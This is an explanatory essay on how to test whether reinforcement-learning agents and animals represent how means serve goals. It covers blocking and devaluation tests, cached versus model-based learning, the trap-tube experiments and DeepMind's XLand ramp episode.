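# Whether trained agents represent how means serve goals: tests that block or replace a means

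## Two kinds of competence, and what blocking a means can distinguish

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and then observes what happens next. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the reward after each step, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. People who see such an agent succeed will readily describe it in terms of ends and means, saying for example that it pulled the lever to get the food. The end, or goal, is the outcome the agent acts to bring about, or that observers say it acts to bring about. A means is any action, tool, route or intermediate state that helps bring about the end.

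Whether the description is literally true depends on what is inside the agent. It may hold a means-end representation, an internal state that encodes that a certain means leads to a certain outcome and helps select the action. Or it may hold only a set of responses that succeeded in training. Both kinds of agent can perform flawlessly, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by success alone. A substitution test might distinguish them. The experimenter blocks, removes or replaces the usual means, leaves the end unchanged, and records what the agent does instead. Psychologists ran early tests of this sort on rats in mazes with blocked paths. Even before that, William James treated the pursuit of fixed ends by varying means as a mark of mind.

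### Two agents outside a room

Suppose a room contains food worth 10 to an agent that starts outside. Pulling a lever opens the door and subtracts 1 for effort, for a net gain of 9. Using a key on the same door subtracts 2, which leaves 8, and climbing through a window subtracts 4, which leaves 6. Two agents have trained here for a long time, and both pull the lever on every trial.

The first agent has a cached policy. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation (or "state"), the probability of each available action. A cached policy consists of stored preferences for actions in situations, with no record of what outcome each action produces. In this agent the preferences take the form of action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the agent simply picks the action with the highest number. A standard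 way to learn such numbers is Q-learning, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out as an update after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it is in now, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but in the example it is 1 and has no effect. The bracket is the difference between what the attempt turned out to be worth and the value the agent had stored. After enough trials, the agent's table for the starting point holds 9 for the lever, 8 for the key and 6 for the window. The table does not record that the 9 came from food or that a door was involved. Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that cached values in general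 summarise past reward and are detached from the outcomes they predict.

The second agent has a world model, meaning information about which outcome follows from which action in which state. Its entries are of the kind that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* illustrates with a driver who knows that a left turn at this intersection leads to Cedar Street. Outside the room the entries are: the lever leads to an open doorway, the key leads to an open doorway, the doorway leads to the food, and the window leads to the food. In symbols, the model holds transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) and rewards R(s,a), and the agent works out the value of an action from them:

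Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in each. An open doorway is worth 10, so the lever's value is −1 + 10 = 9, the key's is −2 + 10 = 8, and the window's is −4 + 10 = 6. These are the same values the first agent has, but computed differently. If the agent computes them when it chooses, by forming and evaluating possible future action sequences, it is doing decision-time planning.

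Textbooks call the two methods "model-free" and "model-based". In model-free training, the agent learns from reward, and its designers give it no explicit world model or planning procedure. The label describes how the agent learned. A table of three numbers trained this way contains no world model, but a large neural network could in principle build something like one during training, and we need an experiment to find out whether it did.

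### Three changes to the room

The simplest substitution test is to break the lever. If the tester removes it, the cached agent picks the highest number left in its table and uses the key. If the lever is still there but dead, each pull loses the agent 1 point and leaves it at the starting point, where its best option still seems to be worth 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's entry therefore falls by half a point per failed pull. Two pulls bring it level with the key at 8, and a third, if needed, puts the key ahead. The agent with the world model corrects one entry, that the lever opens the door, and also switches to the key. It may need fewer pulls, but a cached agent with a higher learning rate would also switch after one or two. Watching an agent try the lever, give up and use the key reveals very little about which kind it is.

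Now suppose the lever is repaired and the doorway behind the door is bricked up. The agent sees the bricks up close, then starts again from the usual spot, where the lever, key and window look the same as before. The cached agent has not used the lever or the key in the meantime, so its three stored values are unchanged and it pulls the lever. It wastes six pulls and two turns of the key before all three values equal 6. By then its effort totals 10, as much as the food is worth. For the other agent, the bricks remove only the link from doorway to food. Its best option from the doorway is now to turn back and climb through the window, which is worth 6. That makes the lever worth 5 and the key 4, compared with 6 for the window, so the agent goes straight to the window.

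Carvalho and colleagues explain the general principle in terms of locality. When a route closes or a state's worth changes, a world model needs correcting only at that spot, whereas a cached value combines everything downstream, so a local change makes many stored numbers wrong at once. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) shows the same contrast in simulated grid mazes. After the agents had learned the shortest path to a reward, the experimenters blocked it, let each agent discover the barrier only from the neighbouring square, and tested what it would do from the original start. A fully model-based agent took the detour, but a cached learner did not, even with one step of look-ahead. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is categorical, since no setting of the learning rate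 or any other parameter made the failing agents take the detour.

The third change, called outcome devaluation, leaves every route open but makes the food worthless. The experimenter then checks, without further training, whether the agent stops working for it. Suppose the agent learns somewhere else that this food is now worth 0. Back at the start, an agent that uses a world model calculates −1 for the lever, −2 for the key and −4 for the window. Doing nothing scores 0, so it stays put. The cached agent still has a stored value of 9 for the lever and pulls it. The test has to come before any further training because a few meals of worthless food would lower the cached values too.

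Devaluation and blocking test different things. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: it should reflect knowledge of how the action is related to its consequences, and the agent should want the outcome at the moment of choice. Spoiling the food mainly tests the second criterion, while putting bricks in the doorway tests the first.

One type of agent passes one test and fails the other, so the two tests shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. It stores a "successor representation", a summary of how much it will visit each state if it carries on as usual. For the lever, that summary includes both the doorway and the food but doesn't record how one leads to the other. The agent multiplies the summary by the current value of each state, so it stops going for the lever as soon as the food is spoiled. If the doorway is bricked up, it still goes for the lever, because the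 summary for the starting point can only change through new trips from there. Russek and colleagues found this split in their successor agent, which found a newly placed reward without further learning but walked up to the barrier in the detour task.

People seem to be somewhere in between. In an experiment that Carvalho and colleagues describe, Momennejad and colleagues taught participants two sequences of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. Participants then relearned only the second half of each sequence, with either the payoffs or the links between states swapped. When they next chose between the two starting points, they adjusted in both conditions, but significantly better when the payoffs had changed.

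| Change | Cached action values | World model, step by step | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever breaks | Key, after some failed pulls | Key | Key, after some failed pulls |
| Bricks fill the doorway | Lever and key first, window later | Window at once | Lever and key first, window later |
| The food becomes worthless | Keeps pulling the lever | Does nothing | Does nothing |

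By the definition above, the successor agent has a coarse means-end representation. It encodes that the lever leads to food, and this helps select the action, but it doesn't represent the door as a step between the two. So it is often more useful to ask how finely a trained agent represents its means than whether it represents them at all.

Real networks will rarely fit neatly into one column of the table. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) therefore proposes a graded measure based on how quickly new information about one place changes the agent's policy everywhere else, which it treats as a key behavioural sign of model-based learning. This is practical for large learning systems, but it gives up the sharp distinction that Russek and colleagues draw, and an intermediate score is hard to interpret.

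### Looking inside the network

With an artificial agent, the experimenter can also examine the network's activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from those activations. For example, while the agent is outside the room and has not yet moved, a probe might predict whether it is about to go in through the doorway. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it to make the choice.

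An activation intervention changes a network's activations while it runs, to test whether they cause its behaviour. The experimenter could leave the doorway clear but set the activations to the pattern that normally accompanies bricks. If the agent then heads for the window, that pattern helps cause its choice. If it keeps pulling the lever, the probe was probably reading something the agent does not use. A means-end representation must encode the link between means and end and help select the action. Probes give evidence of the first, and interventions give evidence of the second. But even a successful intervention is consistent with an agent that has only learned to climb through windows when it detects bricks.

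### What else could explain the behaviour

That last possibility is one of four rival explanations that any substitution test has to address. The first, already seen in the cached agent, is a ranked list of habits. The agent tries the lever, then the key if the lever fails, then the window. This looks resourceful from outside, but no item on the list needs any connection with food. A tester can check for such a list by choosing a blockage that also makes the next item useless. If the doorway is bricked up, an agent working down a list will still try the key, while one that represents the lever and key as ways through the doorway will skip the key.

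It is harder to rule out that the agent learned a separate response to each kind of blockage. If the training trials included days when bricks were visible from the start, "bricks in view" is another state with its own cached values, and the window has the highest. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, show how convincingly such an agent can imitate planning. They simulated a laboratory task in which action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, with occasional crossings, and in which the state more likely to give a reward alternates between a and b. Researchers' favourite sign of a world model in this task was a switch of action after a crossing led to a reward. If A happens to lead to b and is rewarded, an agent that knows the usual links should choose B next time, because B usually leads to b.

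Akam and colleagues built an agent that produces this pattern without forecasting. It treats the last result and its location as one of four cues and learns a fixed response to each, such as "rewarded in b, so choose B". A more elaborate version keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the good one and has a fixed response for each possibility. On a simplified form of the task, this second agent earned about as much reward as a model-based one. The researchers could tell the two apart by fitting rival models to very large sets of simulated choices, but they doubt that this would always work on the smaller data sets of real experiments. They suggest keeping training short, using neural data where behaviour cannot settle the question, or reversing which action leads to which state during the experiment. Reversing the links follows the same logic as the bricks, and an agent with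 fixed responses has much more trouble with it. The test works best when the change is new to the agent, which is difficult to guarantee for a system trained on a vast range of situations.

Some agents may have learned a cruder, more general rule, which is to try something else after a failure. Any environment in which things occasionally break will reward this rule. The simplest model-free agent in the simulations by Akam and colleagues already tends to repeat a choice that was rewarded and drop one that was not. Two observations count against this explanation. The first is a correct first move by an agent that has seen the bricks but has not yet failed at anything, because the rule applies only after a failure. The second is a switch that fits the cause of the failure, because the rule gives no reason to prefer the key after a snapped lever and the window after a blocked doorway.

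The fourth rival, incapacity, applies when the agent fails. An agent stuck at the lever may know what the lever is for but be unable to see the bricks or manage the window. It may also have a world model and use it poorly. In an early blocked-path test on artificial agents, which Sutton reported in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, all three systems learned a world model of a small maze and rehearsed ten imagined steps for every real one. After 1,000 steps, he closed the short path and opened a longer one. Two of the systems reliably found the new route after about 800 further steps. The third obtained almost no more reward in the 2,000 steps for which he followed it, although it too had learned a world model.

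In a companion experiment, Sutton left the old path open and added a shortcut. Only the system with a built-in bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time took it. The other two systems' world models did not include the shortcut, and nothing prompted them to check for one. An agent can therefore ignore a better means because it never explored, which is a different failing from not representing means. A control trial that removes the lever and key and leaves only the window can help narrow down the cause by testing whether the agent can get in that way. If it cannot, we cannot infer anything about what it represents from its failure at the bricked-up doorway.

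## Blocked paths and altered tools in animal experiments

Animal psychologists had to distinguish knowledge of means from well-drilled responses long before anyone trained an artificial agent. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat made the right movement. He concluded that the cats learned by trial and error, making the right movement first by chance and having it strengthened by success. Graziano (1956) recounts in *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat* that Wolfgang Köhler thought this test unfair, because the cat could not see how the box worked and could only find the solution by luck. Köhler proposed that an animal shows intelligence by taking a roundabout course when the obvious one is blocked. In his experiments on Tenerife, the chimpanzees could see the fruit, the obstacle and the possible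 routes.

In Köhler's best-known case, a chimpanzee called Sultan failed for over an hour to reach a banana with either of two hollow sticks. Later, while playing, he happened to hold the sticks end to end, pushed one into the other and ran straight to the bars to pull in the fruit. His immediate use of the longer stick is evidence that he represented how it could serve his goal, because no reward had yet followed the joining of the sticks. The joining itself is little evidence of this, since he discovered it by accident.

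### A block on a shared stretch

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik built a maze in which the longest path could be the right or wrong choice, depending on where the maze was blocked. Three paths of increasing length led from a choice point towards food. Path 2 rejoined Path 1 before the food, and Path 3 bypassed the stretch they shared. A block at point A closed only Path 1, while a block at point B, on the shared stretch, closed Paths 1 and 2.

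In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) rebuilt the maze for simulated rats and based their schedule on the original. On the first day, each rat made one forced run down each path and then nine free runs, by the end of which it should prefer Path 1. On each of the next thirteen days, ten of the twelve runs had a block at A. Doors kept Paths 2 and 3 shut until the rat had walked to the block and back, and then it chose between them. On the fifteenth day, they moved the block to B for seven runs.

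By that point the animal had met a block on Path 1 in 130 runs and had learned to take Path 2 afterwards. An animal relying on a ranked list of habits would therefore take Path 2 again on the first run with the block at B. So would one relying on cached values because, as with the bricked-up doorway, the value of entering Path 2 cannot fall until the animal next walks down it. An animal that represents Path 2 as a way to the common stretch can see that Path 2 is now useless and take Path 3. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats tended to do this, and called it "insight". Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, describe the adjustments as impressively rapid in rats that already knew the maze. Tolman later argued from this and other evidence that rats have a "cognitive map", a flexible internal representation of how places are connected.

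Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, tried to explain such behaviour without maps, focusing on a series of experiments by Norman Maier. Maier's rats first explored a table and learned a route from a particular box to food. Maier then fenced off the food and put each rat down beside the fence. After failing to get through, the rats moved away from the food, climbed a wall, entered the box and took the route they had learned from there.

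According to Hull's explanation, as Graziano describes it, a rat that runs from a box to food starts to make small anticipatory eating movements whenever it is in that box. If the rat later runs to the same box for water, it makes the eating movements there too, the water reinforces them, and they become attached to the alley that leads to the box. When the rat is next hungry and finds the direct path blocked, its hunger sets off these movements and makes it more likely to choose that alley. Charles Osgood noticed that this explanation requires the food training to come before the water training, whereas on Maier's view the order should make no difference.

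A similar chain could explain the rat's choice in the 1930 maze. If the entrance to Path 2 triggers an anticipation of the common stretch, and the block has made that stretch unpleasant, the rat will turn away from Path 2. But an internal state that links a path with what lies along it, and that changes the rat's choice, is most of what a means-end representation requires. Hull's account is therefore a serious alternative to Maier's appeal to insight, but gives much less reason to doubt that the rat represents where the paths lead.

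The simulation by Martinet and colleagues suggests one way a map could produce the result. Each small group of units in their network stands for a place, and exploration strengthens the links between neighbouring places. To plan, the network sends a signal backwards from the food through these links, and the signal weakens at every step. The simulated rat moves toward the strongest signal, which arrives along the shortest open route. A block stops the signal, so with the block at B only the signal along Path 3 gets through. The 40 simulated rats chose Path 3 significantly more often than Path 2.

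The simulation does not show that real rats work this way, but it does show that a simulated agent can have a map and still fail the test. In a maze four times as large, Martinet and colleagues removed a second population of units that represented whole corridors. The signal then faded into noise before it reached the choice point, and the simulated rats showed no significant preference between Paths 2 and 3. They still had a map of the maze, but it was too fine-grained for planning over that distance, so they behaved like animals without one.

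### How later maze experiments fared

Spiers and Gilbert note that later studies found that rodents and other animals take detours, but that the behavioural evidence for cognitive maps remains in dispute. The clearest record of failed replications is for a different, more famous maze, the "sunburst", which Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish described in 1946. They trained 56 rats to follow a winding route to food, with a lamp behind the food box, then blocked the route and opened a fan of 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one that led to where the food had been.

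In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) collected the 13 published studies that used this maze or a close variant, including the original. Animals or people preferred the shortcut at above-chance rates in only 17% of the 47 experiments in these studies. They preferred paths next to the old training route in 32% and showed no clear preference in 26%. Rats in later experiments did not generally walk towards the light, even when experimenters moved it, although critics had long suspected that the original rats had simply done so. Duvelle and Grieves found no single factor that explains why the first result was so strong.

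The sunburst failures don't refute Tolman and Honzik's 1930 result. The sunburst test requires an animal to take a shortcut it has never walked, in an apparatus it has never seen, and Duvelle and Grieves point out that a new apparatus can trigger exploration or anxiety. Tolman and Honzik's rats had walked all three paths and only had to work out which of them a block had closed. That inference is easier, and it is closer to what a substitution test requires. Still, the sunburst failures are a good reason not to rely much on one celebrated rat experiment from the same laboratory.

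The sunburst experiment also had a scoring problem, because the recorded choices were the outcomes of a search. A choice counted only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took three and a half minutes on average. Every rat first entered the blocked training route, and none settled on a path before tentatively exploring more than one other. The scorers also excluded the six leftmost paths, and if a rat chose one of these, they used its second choice.

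Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish also assumed the conclusion in their definitions. In their paper (reprinted in 1992), "x expects food at location L" is true exactly when "x runs down path P" is true, given certain training and test conditions. This ties "expects" to observable behavior, but it ignores the possibility that a rat runs down the path for some other reason, which the controls have to rule out.

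*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* lists stricter criteria for what counts as taking a new route. The animal must take the route on the first trial, and the choice must not repeat a response that earlier training rewarded. No cue that the animal has directly associated with the goal can be in view. The choice must also not be explainable by path integration, in which an animal tracks its own turns and distances and so knows the direct line back. One team that tried to meet all four criteria put a ceiling over the maze and turned it to a random orientation before each trial. They carried the rats there in an opaque box, played white noise, and washed the maze with vinegar between trials to remove scent.

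### Spoiling the food, after short and long training

A block tests what an animal knows about routes. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed the food instead, to test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, while a second kind arrived regardless of what they did. Later, with the lever absent, the experimenters injected some rats with lithium chloride after feeding them the pellet they had worked for, and others after feeding them the free one. Lithium chloride makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered any pellets, and the rats with an aversion to the pellet they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

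The free pellets control for general sickness and loss of appetite. All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one kind of food, so neither can explain the difference between the groups. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the pellet elsewhere. Heyes and Dickinson later drew on experiments like this for their criteria for when an animal acts on a belief and a desire.

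The result depends on how much training the animal has had. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before devaluing the pellets. Rats with 100 then pressed less, but rats with 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, report the same general pattern from later work: behaviour is sensitive to its outcome early on, but after extensive training animals often continue to work for food they no longer want. The reward schedule also affects the result. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats rewarded after a number of presses stayed sensitive to devaluation, while rats rewarded for the first press after a delay did not, even with similar amounts of training. On the second schedule,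 pressing faster brings hardly any more food, so the rat has less opportunity to notice that its pressing matters.

The overtrained rats had not necessarily forgotten what the lever did. Mugan and colleagues cite experiments in which animals remained sensitive to devaluation after disruption of the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits. The simplest reading is that long training adds a habit that takes control of the response, while knowledge of the outcome may survive alongside it. So a failed devaluation test shows that no representation of the outcome was governing the behaviour at that moment, but the animal may still have had one.

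A change in the task can also bring planning back. Mugan and colleagues describe a maze where rats turn left or right for food and the experimenters switch the correct side without warning. Early in training, the rats hesitate at the junction and look from side to side. With practice they stop hesitating and their paths become stereotyped, but the hesitation returns after a switch. A blocked path likewise signals to an animal that something has changed, whereas after devaluation away from the lever, nothing at the lever signals the change. An overtrained animal might therefore pass a blocking test and fail a devaluation test for reasons unrelated to how well it represents routes or outcomes.

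### When the payoff changes and when the route changes

The successor representation, the agent from the food room that passed devaluation but failed the bricked-up doorway, explains a different mixture of passes and failures. Carvalho and colleagues define its summary of future visits as an expected, discounted count for each pair of states, a starting state s and a later state x:

M(s,x) = E[ 1(s₁=x) + γ 1(s₂=x) + γ² 1(s₃=x) + … ]

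Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the next states, and 1(s₁=x) equals 1 if the next state is x and 0 otherwise. With R(x) for the reward in state x, the value of a state is then:

V(s) = Σ M(s,x) R(x)

In an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017), people relearned the second half of two sequences, which separates the two parts of this formula. The first sequence, A₁ → A₂ → A₃, ends in $10, and the second, B₁ → B₂ → B₃, ends in $1. With γ set to 1, a successor agent stores M(A₁,A₃) = 1 and M(B₁,B₃) = 1, so A₁ is worth 10 and B₁ is worth 1.

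In one condition the payoffs change places, and participants learn this by starting from A₂ and B₂. The agent updates R(A₃) to 1 and R(B₃) to 10. Its stored visits are still correct, so the formula immediately gives the correct values, 1 for A₁ and 10 for B₁, and the agent's preference reverses. In the other condition the payoffs stay where they are, but A₂ now leads to B₃ and B₂ to A₃. The correct values for A₁ and B₁ are again 1 and 10, but the agent still has M(A₁,A₃) = 1, so it gives A₁ a value of 10 and makes the wrong choice.

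The learning rule shows why the error persists. After a step from s to s′, the agent makes this correction for every state x:

M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + η [ 1(s′=x) + γ M(s′,x) − M(s,x) ]

Only the entries for s, the state it has just left, change, so trips that begin at A₂ leave the entries for A₁ alone.

A learner with only cached values should therefore adjust in neither condition, a pure successor learner should adjust only when the payoffs change, and one that plans with a full world model should adjust equally well in both. The people in the experiment adjusted in both conditions, but better when the payoffs changed, so none of these learners alone matches them. Their behaviour fits either a mixture of successor representation and planning or a successor learner that rehearses remembered steps between trials, gradually correcting the entries for its starting points.

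A rat with only a successor representation should therefore have failed in the 1930 maze, because it would learn nothing new about where Path 2 leads by running up to the block at B. If Tolman and Honzik's rats did take Path 3 at the first opportunity, they had either something closer to a step-by-step model or time to rehearse.

### The trap tube

Experiments with tools alter the means itself without changing the animal's route. In the trap-tube task, food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, to one side of a central hole that opens into a small cup, the trap. The animal must push the food out with a stick. If it inserts the stick at the end farther from the food, the stick passes over the trap and pushes the food out the near end. If it inserts the stick at the near end, the food falls into the trap.

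Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave the task to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one of them learned to solve it reliably. They then turned the tube over so the trap pointed upwards and could no longer catch anything. The monkey kept inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. She seems to have learned a rule about distance that happened to keep the food out of the trap.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In a 1995 study by Limongelli, Sarah Boysen and Visalberghi, two of five chimpanzees mastered the tube. Both still succeeded when the experimenters moved the trap away from the middle, so that following the distance rule would often fail. But they might have been following a different rule, such as "push the food away from the hole", without understanding what the hole would do. The upturned trap was meant to test for this. The one chimpanzee that mastered the tube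 in Daniel Povinelli's *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) kept avoiding the trap even when it was upturned and harmless.

But an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, since the food comes out either way. Silva, Page and Silva (2005) found that adult humans given the same upturned tube also tended to keep avoiding the trap, though they presumably knew that food doesn't fall upwards. Continued avoidance is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and the control is more informative when an animal does stop avoiding the trap. Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested ten great apes with a wider tube that let them rake food towards themselves as well as push it away. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked, yet the same three failed the original version, in which they had to push. Their difficulty with that version seems to have been with pushing at least as much as with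 understanding the trap.

In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues tested rooks, which belong to the crow family, with a tube containing two traps. One trap caught the food, and the other looked similar but let the bird have it. Seven of eight rooks learned to choose correctly. The researchers then combined the two kinds of trap that had been harmless before, and plugged the ends of the tube or lowered it to the floor so that one of the two now kept the food from the bird. The rooks could no longer choose by familiar appearance, and only one solved these versions.

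Alex Taylor and colleagues reported in 2009 that three of six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild, solved a two-trap tube. The three kept succeeding when the researchers removed arbitrary visual features that had coincided with success, and they also solved a table with a trap in it that looked different but worked on the same principle. But they failed when one side of the tube had a working trap and the other a plain hole. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows reasoned about causes. The success on the table supports this conclusion, but the failure with the hole suggests that whatever the crows represented covered only some of the ways food can be lost. Researchers have since given versions of the trap tube to reinforcement-learning agents.

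### Controls for a substitution test

These experiments suggest five controls, each aimed at a different way of passing or failing for the wrong reason.

- Score the first response, before the agent has any feedback from the changed situation. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* notes that most detour studies test the same animals repeatedly, and that several find improvement over trials, which may be ordinary learning. The agent does need some way to detect the change before it chooses, or a wrong first response shows only that it was uninformed.

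- Offer a useless look-alike along with a working substitute. It should resemble the usual tool more closely than the working one does, so that an agent choosing by appearance picks the wrong one. The choice also has to cost something, for the reason that Silva and colleagues' human participants made plain.

- Use a block that disables several means at once, and on other trials a block that disables only one. An agent that always jumped to the longest path would pass Tolman and Honzik's test with the block at B. It would fail with the block at A, where Path 2 is still open and shorter.

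- Devalue the end and leave every means working. An agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should stop, and it should keep working for a second outcome that has not lost its value. It is worth running this test after both short and long training, since Adams's rats would have led to opposite conclusions at 100 and 500 presses.

- Include a case with no substitute. An agent that has only learned to try something else after a failure will go on to the next object or path even when none can work. The psychologist Robert Woodworth made a similar point about the sunburst maze, where the food box was visibly gone: a rat that understood its situation should have been confused and might have chosen no path at all. In one replication that Duvelle and Grieves describe, 53% of the rats made no final choice. But a rat may also stop because it is frightened, and in a related maze rats urinated and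 defecated significantly more during the test. The case with no substitute therefore needs a matching trial, equally strange to the agent, in which one means still works.

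## Reinforcement-learning agents given unfamiliar tools

Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, rebuilt the trap tube as a 12-by-12 grid. Food lies inside a tube with a trap at one end and an exit at the other, and only the food can pass through the exit. The agent sees the colour of every cell. It has to grab a stick, get the food out of the tube and walk to it within 50 steps. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the food and 0 otherwise.

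The researchers changed the puzzle in three ways, named after kinds of knowledge that Amanda Seed and colleagues had distinguished in animals. "Perceptual" changes alter the layout, including the size of the tube and the positions of the stick, trap, exit, food and agent. "Structural" changes recolour everything except the agent and the food. "Symbolic" changes swap the stick's appearance with that of another object, so the stick may look like a trap.

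In one experiment, the agents trained on a single fixed layout. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed to solve it in any of five runs. With a curiosity bonus added, the method succeeded in all five, after about 102,000 attempts on average. To produce this bonus, the network learns to predict the results of its own actions and receives extra reward where its predictions are wrong. It therefore has some information about what its actions lead to, but it doesn't use the predictions directly to choose actions. None of the agents could solve an altered puzzle, which isn't surprising because a memorised sequence of moves is enough for a layout that never changes.

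In the other experiment, the agents trained on puzzles that combined all three kinds of change. Wenke and colleagues then tested them on each kind of change alone and in combination:

| What differs from the original puzzle | Solved without curiosity bonus | Solved with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Stick's appearance swapped | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
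| Layout and swap | 7% | 29.7% |
| Colours and swap | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

These agents almost never solved a new layout in familiar colours, which should be fairly easy for an agent that represented what the stick and the exit do. They did better on every set that included a swap, probably because most of their training puzzles contained one. In training, the stick could take the appearance of any of four kinds of object, only one of which was its own. Their success seems to have depended more on what was common in training than on how the tube works.

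The zeros for new colours are harder to interpret. If the trap and the exit both have unfamiliar colours, the agent can't tell which is which until it tries one, and it then has to remember the result for the rest of the attempt. An agent could fail at that because it explores badly or forgets, even if it represents the stick as a means of getting food out. The test lacks one of the controls from the animal experiments, a way for the agent to detect the change before it acts.

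### Ramps in XLand

Wenke and colleagues thought the same agents might master these puzzles with enough computing power. DeepMind soon applied far more computing power to a much wider range of tasks, though not to the trap tube. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with floors at different heights and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

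The agent sees the world from its own position and also receives its goal as a logical formula. The building blocks are simple relations, such as one thing being near, on, seeing or holding another, and each is either true (1) or false (0). A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of relations that must all hold. For example:

on(black pyramid, orange floor) OR near(black pyramid, yellow sphere)

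If φᵢⱼ is the j-th relation in option i, the reward in state s is:

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. The agent earns this reward at every step where the goal is satisfied, but the reward is not among its inputs, so the network has to recognise success from the image and the formula.

The network also produces a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come, for the whole goal and for each option. In one episode, the agent had picked up the black pyramid and was looking for a way to the orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The value estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere. The agent flexibly switched to another acceptable outcome rather than finding another means to the same one.

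The ramp episode comes closer to a substitution test. The goal was to be near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, and the world had no ramp up to that floor. In training, the world generator had always left the upper floors accessible. The goal formula specified only the end, with no instruction to build anything. The agent walked around the block and began throwing objects. After around five seconds, a slab landed with one side resting on the upper floor. The agent froze it there with a gadget that holds an object still for five seconds. A moment later the pyramid was in view beyond the slab, the value estimate rose steeply, and the agent walked up.

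Stooke and colleagues take the rise in the value estimate as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. The rise shows that the network distinguished this scene from the earlier ones before the agent reached the pyramid. It may also show that the network treated a propped-up slab much like the ramps in its training. But a cached value would also rise, because a slope leading up to the target had usually preceded reward. Seeing the pyramid could also have raised the estimate by itself. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show the agent the same view with the slab ending just short of the ledge.

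The rise is also poor evidence that the agent threw the slab to make a ramp. A value estimate should already include what the agent expects to achieve, so if the agent had planned a ramp, the estimate should have been fairly high from the start. A sharp jump fits better with a lucky throw, although a planner whose throws usually miss would show a jump too. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may have had a general habit of moving things around when nothing else worked. Training could plausibly have produced such a habit, because the first two generations earned reward by satisfying a goal, undoing it and satisfying it again, and later generations learned partly by imitating them.

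The freezing is harder to explain away, because the agent held the slab still just when it was useful. To judge how strong this evidence is, we would need to know how often the agent also freezes slabs that have landed somewhere useless.

Stooke and colleagues also grouped similar activation patterns in the network and checked whether the groups matched facts about the situation. The activations indicated whether the agent was currently in a rewarding state, whether it was holding an object, and whether one relation or several still had to change. This is good evidence that the network represents the end and some of the progress towards it. A means-end representation would need to link a slab to an upper floor here, and none of these facts is such a link.

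### The clips and the table

DeepMind's blog post showed clips of the agents reaching the purple pyramid in several ways. The paper also listed its hand-written test tasks and marked those in which the agent ever obtained any reward:

| Task | Any reward? |
|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1: use objects to reach a target on a higher floor | No |
| Tool Use Gap 1: reach an object across a gap in the floor | Yes |
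| Tool Use Gap 2: the same with a bigger gap | No |

Daniel Kokotajlo raised this conflict on the forum LessWrong in *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*. The ramps had impressed him more than any other result, but he wondered whether DeepMind had picked out a few lucky clips. The clips showed agents using objects to climb to a higher floor, but in the table they earned no reward on what sounded like the same task. He later added that the table might contain a typo, because a chart in the blog post showed a score above zero for "tool use".

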